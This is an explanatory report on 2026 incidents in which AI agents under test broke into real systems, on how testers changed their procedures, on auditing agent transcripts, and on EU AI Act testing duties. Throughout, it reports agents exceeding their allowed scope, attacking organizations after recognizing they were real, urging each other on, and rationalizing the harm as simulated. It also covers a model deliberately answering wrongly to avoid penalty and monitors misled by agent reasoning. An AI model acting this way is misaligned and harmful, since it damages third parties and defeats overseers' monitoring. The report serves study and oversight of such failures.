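In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. By Anthropic's account, the testers told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated and asked it to attack, and it did. Irregular also described its cases as a setup problem. It told Semafor that none was a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

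Good evidence supports part of this explanation. A closed connection would have prevented every accident in Irregular's environments. Small changes to the setup also changed the models' behavior when Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts. The research model had searched for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came just before the next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

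But an open connection doesn't explain why a model kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic revised its view and attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

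In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. To test those statements, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly read them that way about 1 percent of the time.

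The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned the original plan only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

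The replays also make the research model's decision to stop less reassuring. When researchers restarted the model near that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three cases is somewhat stronger evidence, but three cases are too few to show that a model will stop reliably.

These experiments have weaknesses. The replays began partway through an attack, so the earlier steps may be one reason a model continued. Anthropic also relied on AI models to classify most of the results, and it was investigating its own products.

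AISI's test is independent evidence that the choice of model affects whether an agent goes outside its limits, since nobody had left the connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 went outside the limits in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs weren't fully independent of each other, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents. AISI also made mistakes. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, and no instruction forbade deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

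According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's review of this case, published on October 23, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after researchers told the model that it was dealing with real developers.

OpenAI blamed both its models and its own precautions at the start of its August report. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents with no honest way to finish kept looking for other ways, and messages from other agents encouraged them. Some agents read the same messages but refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". In later tests, OpenAI's ordinary product instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

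The evidence therefore suggests that poor isolation, impossible tasks and vague instructions created the danger, and that the models differed in how readily they attacked under those conditions. Google's claim that the model did not misbehave in its case is the hardest to assess because it rests on a short statement, while Anthropic has published a transcript and the results of its replays.

### What the testers changed

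OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its parameters. It is moving tests into more isolated environments and now requires automated monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are paged for the most severe alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

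OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The pause rule may matter more, because in June an alert did reach the right people and they let the test continue.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and resumed them under new rules. A live monitor now blocks an agent that tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with reduced safeguards have to commit to several practices:

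- They verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- They confirm that each task has a solution, since agents tend to look elsewhere when it has none.
- They state which systems and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
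- They monitor each run as it happens and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The live monitors reliably did, but a different set, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its situation can repeat the model's mistake. The company added a misconfigured challenge scenario to its pre-release checks. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

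AISI now requires testers to justify internet access in each case instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding live monitoring, starting to check that tasks are solvable, and searching its past tests for similar behavior. Before the incident, it relied on general security monitoring that was not designed to follow a test in progress.

Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures but did not describe them. In the Meta case, Irregular said it was strengthening the security of its tests. By September, it was telling reporters that it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier. In The Record, a cybersecurity news site, one security executive called Irregular's published account of the accidents "full of excuses", and a professor objected to its statement that there was no evidence of a breach of customer systems, because Irregular's customers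 are the AI companies, not the organizations their models attacked.

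## Auditing the records of simulated tests

Anthropic discovered its agents' break-ins only when it reviewed the records of finished tests. An audit of such records checks whether they support a developer's claims about its tests and whether the developer missed anything that happened. Simulated tests need this check because outsiders usually see only a percentage and a short description, and cannot watch the runs.

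### What a score leaves out

Suppose that the invoice assistant pays only 2 of 100 false bills in a simulated mailbox, but the tool for opening attachments crashed in 60 of the runs. The assistant never read those 60 bills, so the low score isn't evidence that it would have rejected them. The score doesn't include the crashes, so an auditor would find them only by reading the transcripts.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases in which test scores were misleading. Some agents raised their scores by copying answers they found online. In other tests, problems with tools accounted for half or more of the failures, so the scores understated what the agents could do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own capability tests.

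Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, the 13 agents solved 20.8 percent of all tasks, and 40.0 percent of the sound ones, in all five attempts. They must therefore have solved almost none of the flawed tasks reliably. The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were less likely to find flaws that raise scores.

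Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same overall score, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. This difference would matter a lot to the owner of the invoice assistant, because a fraudster will also keep pressing.

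Developers rely on tests when they decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, the Associated Press reports. If the evidence behind such a decision is wrong, a company may release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

Records can also reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

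### Costs and objections

Developers have good reasons not to hand over every transcript in full. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, personal data and, after an accident, details of how to break into a victim's systems. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organizations affected. Readers may also learn how to do harm from transcripts of hacking or biology tests. If the transcripts of a benchmark become public, later models may learn the answers from them.

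Giving outside investigators limited access solves part of this problem. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Redwood Research adds that the investigators were not paid for the work and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Readers therefore know what the investigators left out, though they still have to trust them.

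Reading the records also takes a long time. At ten minutes per run, one person would need about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work, to read the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review. Many runs would take longer to read, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. AI models read faster, but they may have to read very long transcripts several times while testers refine the instructions.

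Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from running more tests, though they recognize that a tester with a fixed budget might prefer more runs. They did not measure the difference, and some of them work for organizations that make transcript-reading tools. They also argue that better test design can't replace reading transcripts, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Their own case supports this, since half the tasks in a widely used test turned out to be faulty.

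The most serious drawback is false assurance. An auditor may confirm that the transcripts match the published score even though the tasks were too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning. The cars' software recognized laboratory tests and cut emissions while they ran. An accurate record of such a test would have shown low emissions, so an auditor would have had to compare it with measurements from the road to detect the manipulation.

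### What an auditor needs

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of a run into what the agent received, what it did, and what it submitted and how the judge graded it. An auditor would need all of this and some records from outside the run:

- **Complete transcripts.** These include every instruction the agent received, which may come from the test's designers, the scaffolding software and the model's maker. Without the instructions, an auditor can't tell whether an action broke them.
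- **Network logs.** A transcript shows which commands an agent gave, while a network log shows which machines it reached. AISI discovered its agents' misconduct through unusual data transfers, before anyone had read the transcripts.
- **Versions of the model and the test environment.** A product name is not enough. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which may behave differently from the one customers use.
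- **The judge's instructions and verdicts.** An auditor can then grade a sample of runs again and estimate how often the judge was wrong.
- **Excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion.** Testers often discard incomplete runs, but these can be the ones that matter. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package ended when its session timed out, so a rule that dropped timed-out runs would have removed it.
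- **Proof that nobody altered the records.** Qi and colleagues call for logs that reveal tampering, but they don't set out a method.

A common method in computer security is a hash chain. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Each fingerprint in the chain depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of record n = hash(record n + fingerprint of record n − 1)

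If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint and every later one change. A developer could send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every evening, so that the outsider could detect any later change to that day's records. This also protects confidential material, because the outsider learns nothing about the records' contents.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the developer made it, or that the developer recorded every run. The test software could make missing runs visible by adding a numbered entry to the chain before each run starts. The developer would then need to explain any entry that has no transcript.

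### Finding six runs among 141,006

An auditor who can't read everything might read a random sample. If r of N runs contain an incident and the auditor reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^r

In its first review, Anthropic found six relevant runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95 percent chance, an auditor would have had to read about 55,400 runs.

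An auditor could also find one relevant run and still miss other incidents. The six runs belonged to three incidents, two of which consisted of a single run each.

| Runs read at random | Chance of finding at least one of the six runs | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 137,500 | over 99.9% | 95% |

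A random sample is still useful for finding common problems. If a broken tool spoils 5 percent of the runs, an auditor who reads 100 will almost certainly see it. If the auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no incidents, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all runs contain one, which could still be more than 400 of the 141,006.

Auditors need a targeted search to find rare events. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, ran into errors or limits, or solved hard tasks after failing easy ones. An auditor of a hacking test could also look at any run that contacted a public internet address.

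A targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, according to the Associated Press. Its job was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A search for hacking commands would probably have missed this run, because the agent only filled in a form.

A review can also miss incidents because its designers left out some of the transcripts. Anthropic's fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the first review left out, so even a larger random sample from the same 141,006 runs would not have found it. An auditor therefore needs a list of every test the developer ran, and should sample randomly from all of them as well as search for particular kinds of harm.

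### When AI models read the transcripts

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from AISI and its American counterpart, describe how to build an automated reader. Their example uses hacking tests in which models had done worse than expected. After reading some of the transcripts, they suspected that the models were refusing parts of the task. They first used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, to search for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry". This missed refusals that were worded differently, so they gave a language model definitions of four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and had it classify each run.

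In early trials, the model assigned to grade transcripts sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead. Dubois and colleagues warn that a model may also refuse to analyze a transcript, miss details in the middle of a long one, or report something that isn't there. They recommend requiring the model to explain its verdict and cite the passage it relies on, then having people check a sample that includes transcripts the model did not flag.

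Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, to measure how accurately GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify which failures in the airline transcripts were caused by flaws in the test. The table compares the models' answers with the researchers' own verdicts on the 50 tasks and includes a separate review by people at Amazon.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks found (of 25) | False alarms |
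|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models missed very little but flagged many sound tasks, so they would be useful for a first pass that people then check. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. The models' answers may also have influenced the researchers' verdicts, because the researchers made their final checks after running the models.

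As with judges, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. In a set of 141,006 runs with six relevant ones, even a reader with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,400 runs.

A quick first filter can reduce the number of transcripts a model has to read. In its wider search, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, so Claude had to read only about 2 percent of the transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that misses 30 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 24 percent of the time. Anthropic also used Claude to judge Claude, and Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models.

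Anthropic also measured how much an agent's reasoning can mislead the model that reads it. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. In another incident, the monitor flagged the harm only because the agent had noticed it and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. An auditor who uses a model to read the records would therefore do better to run it twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without.

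Like any random sample, a random check of the unflagged runs can miss serious cases, which may occur only once in many thousands of runs. An auditor can instead plant artificial transcripts that contain known misconduct and count how many the reader finds. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples to validate a reader when real ones are scarce. The result applies only to misconduct that resembles the planted examples.

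### Comparing the simulation with the world

Even accurate records of an unrealistic test are poor evidence of what an agent will do once deployed. An auditor can first compare the simulated people's conversations with those of real people given the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did with simulated customers. Without human data, an auditor can at least rerun the test with a different model playing the customer, as Seshadri and colleagues did, and distrust any result that changes.

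Transcripts also show when a simulated person's mistake has spoiled a test. In the airline benchmark, the agent failed one task because the customer confused the direction of a flight, and another because the customer canceled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. If a simulated supplier gave the invoice assistant the wrong order number, the assistant would be correct to refuse payment, but the refusal would count as a failure under an answer key written for the right number.

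Varying the scenario shows whether a result depends on one setup. In Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about three times as many runs as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In coding tasks that the models could not finish without probing or breaking out of their test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 percent of runs, compared with 59 percent for Mythos 5. Neither model attacked anyone in a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. An auditor who saw only one of these tests would be misled about how the two models compare.

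### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because it would be penalized for doing too well. The clue that reveals a test can be very small. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a folder named "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

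Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the model treated something as fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. In 76 percent of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because in these simulations the models were right that something was fake.

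But Mythos 5 had said the same thing while attacking real systems. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss misconduct just because the agent called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognized a test is to search the transcripts for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay", as Dubois and colleagues recommend. But a model may recognize a test without writing so, which makes the absence of these words weak evidence that it didn't. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 incident to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged it 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the researchers described the question as private.

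Testers can learn more by changing the clues that suggest a test and seeing whether the agent's actions change. They could run the invoice assistant with obviously invented company names, then with realistic names and a believable history of past bills. If it pays more false bills in the realistic version, the original test made it look safer than it is. If the rates are similar, recognizing the test probably matters less, although the realistic version may contain clues that the testers haven't noticed.

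### Records that outsiders hold

Auditors can also look for traces that agents left on other organizations' systems. Transluce did this for agents that had reached websites through public services that recorded their requests. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes Transluce's earlier work with records from urlquery.net, a web security service. Those records showed agent activity as far back as March 6, 2026, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

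*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website and made a crude attempt to get past its normal filters. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no sign that agents had obtained private information.

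The agents were probably working on a harmless research task. Their requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark, about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6 percent of those used settings that fit the question. This is good evidence that nobody had told the agents to hack anything. A developer that searched only the records of its hacking tests would therefore have missed these requests.

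Outside records are also incomplete. They do not include the agents' instructions or reasoning, so Cable and colleagues could not determine the purpose of some unusual requests. They also show only traffic that passed through the services that kept them. The researchers found similar activity at Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests contained attempted attacks, but could not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. OpenAI told reporters it was reviewing the findings, and the Canadian government said it saw no sign of a breach.

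An auditor with the developer's transcripts could settle many of these questions by matching the times and addresses of the requests. The comparison would also show that the developer's records are incomplete if a website recorded a visit from its agent and the developer has no transcript of it. On September 25, more than three months after the attempted attack, Transluce told the Department of Education about it. A public archive can thus provide a check on a developer that has not looked for such incidents or has not told anyone what it found.

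### What a report should disclose

Most readers will never see a transcript, so they depend on what the developer publishes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to set out what such a report should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist covers six subjects:

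- **The threat.** The report explains which danger the test concerns, gives an example question and answer, and states what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability.
- **The test and its grading.** It gives the number of questions and how the testers scored them. If a model did the grading, it states whether anyone compared that model's verdicts with those of people or other models.
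- **The setup.** It identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods testers used to get the best performance from it.
- **The results.** It gives averages or maximums, the number of runs and the uncertainty, as well as results under other conditions.
- **A comparison.** It shows how people did on the same test, or explains why there is no human comparison and offers another.
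- **The interpretation.** It says what would prove the conclusions wrong, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

Some details of a test would help a criminal if published. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The same approach could work for transcripts of agent tests, since an auditor could confirm that the transcripts support the score without publishing the attacks.

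McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the STREAM standard to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Extending it to red-teaming would require larger changes, because the attackers adapt and there is no fixed list of questions. A version for agents would have to cover what the attackers knew, how many tries they had and how they chose their attacks. It would also need items for the agent's tools and permissions, its internet access, the realism of simulated people, and any runs the testers excluded. STREAM's checklist has no separate items for these.

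The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a company could satisfy every item by fully describing an easy test. A careful reader would at least have enough information to notice that the test was easy.

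## Laws that call for adversarial testing

The STREAM standard is optional, but some companies are now legally required to test their models. The European Union requires companies that make the most capable models to do adversarial testing. In the United States, the federal government asks for early access to some models but cannot require it. California and New York require large developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks.

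| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adversarial testing, with documentation | Especially before the model first goes on the market | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Access for classified tests of hacking skill | Up to 30 days before wider release | Government agencies |
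| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, but no particular test | By the time of release | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosures similar to California's | From January 2027 | The public and the state |

### The European duty to test

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts most AI systems by their intended use. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training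 took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Under Article 55, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market (the "provider") must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). According to the Act's preamble, these evaluations are necessary in particular before the model first goes on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*).

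Article 55 doesn't specify which attacks a company should try or how many are enough. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and find another way to show that they do. Gardhouse and colleagues say that signing brings a presumption of compliance, though under the Code's terms it isn't conclusive evidence.

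### What the Code asks for

Every signatory to the Code must examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code lists red-teaming as one of several methods for doing this, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

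Other provisions of the Code require both main kinds of agent test. In capability tests, companies must draw out the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the criminals they are worried about would, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also test whether the model's safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior.

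The Code is more specific about the resources testers need than about the attacks they should try. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

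Companies have to complete a full assessment before release and run lighter tests throughout a model's life. They must update their report if something undermines their case that the model is safe, such as a serious incident, a near miss or access to new tools. For their most capable models on the market, they must generally send the AI Office an update every six months.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions, or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. If they found no one, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while few organizations can do the work, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

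After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model. They promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing it or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing private data. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This form of safe harbor protects only evaluators, not everyone who probes a model.

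### Who reads the results

By the time a model goes on the market, the company has to give the AI Office a report on its tests, without redactions unless national security laws require them. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report by that date and the full one up to 15 business days later. The full report must include all results relevant to systemic risk, an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample could be the transcript of a run.

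Five transcripts are enough to reveal a fault that spoils most runs. If the attachment tool crashed in 60 of the invoice assistant's 100 runs, a random sample of five would include at least one crash about 99 percent of the time. But if an event occurred in only one of the 100 runs, the sample would include it about 5 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and companies must add any transcript that matters to understanding a risk. However, companies have to recognize such a transcript before they can add it, and several failed to notice their agents' break-ins for months.

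Signatories publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove trade secrets and details that would weaken security. Small and medium-sized companies can also give less detail in the full report, which goes to the AI Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not gained access, although the British institute had already tested it.

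Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt a business more than a fine.

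The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the safety and security of models, including independent outside evaluations, and the other covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, and it can fine companies that give false or incomplete information.

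Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she explained that models had become so advanced that evaluators need great expertise and enough time. The Commission had therefore also sent the companies guidance on how it expects outside evaluation to work.

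Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it. It is less certain whether the Commission has the staff to use them well. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy staff and worked on many subjects besides safety. METR, which mainly tests what frontier models can do as agents, had 30 employees. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR.

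Outsiders have few ways to start an investigation. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so an organization hacked by an agent could not use it to report a breach of Article 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, and people who work with a model's provider can report anonymously as whistleblowers.

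### Models that never go on sale

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Providers must also notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. These provisions would make little sense if a company's duties began only at release.

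But the Act is product legislation, as Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares, and its main concepts are "placing on the market" and "putting into service". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service. On this reading, a model is outside the Act until release if its developer uses it only internally and does not put a system built on it into service. The paper points out that the Act could then, oddly, cover internal systems based on weaker, specialized models but not those based on more capable general ones.

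The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows the gap by extending the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's products might be covered. A model that only takes tests is less clearly covered, although a regulator could argue that breaking into a service with European users affects their rights.

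The Commission's reading is most convincing for models that later go on sale, since companies have to test those before release, and weaker for models that are never sold. The same uncertainty could matter after an accident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Even if the Act covers an unreleased model, some of the AI Office's strongest powers may not help, because making a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model doesn't prevent harm from one that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that companies can also say they have shut the model down and now use a different one. He suggested that regulators clarify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes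 the problem.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, but he wants the Commission to give it more political support, money and technical expertise. The two positions are compatible, because a well-staffed office could use its powers over released models immediately while courts or lawmakers settle the question of unreleased ones.

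### Who has to test the agent

Suppose one company makes a model, a second adds tools and sells the result as an invoice assistant, and a small firm uses the assistant to pay bills. Under the AI Act, the first company is the model's provider, the second is the system's provider, and the small firm is the deployer. Article 55 requires adversarial testing only from the model's provider, which knows the least about the assistant's mailbox, bank connection and permissions.

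Starting with the model has advantages. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that some protections, such as preventing a model from repeating private training data, work better there because otherwise every company that builds an agent would have to add its own. The Code also tells model providers to test with the tools they expect customers to use, but providers cannot foresee every combination. If the second company lets the assistant pay any account without approval, no test of the model will reveal that decision.

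The second company has security duties of its own only if the assistant is a "high-risk" system. This category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. Paying a firm's bills doesn't obviously fall under any of these. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses, but an assistant built only for invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The high-risk rules have been delayed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

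Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's guidance on attacks is incomplete. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting a weakness, and it lists threats such as tampering with training data. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticizes the list for leaving out prompt injection. The article's general wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a bill, but a company that tested only for the listed threats could miss the attack most relevant to its agent.

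The small firm has even fewer obligations. If the assistant were high-risk, the firm would mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Yet the firm may be the one that decides which accounts the assistant can use.

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose closing these gaps without a new law. They want the unfinished technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly. They also want the AI Office to explain how far model providers must anticipate their customers' agents, and who is responsible when interactions between agents cause harm. This would be quicker than amending the Act, but the standards would not help with agents that aren't high-risk.

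### Voluntary tests in the United States

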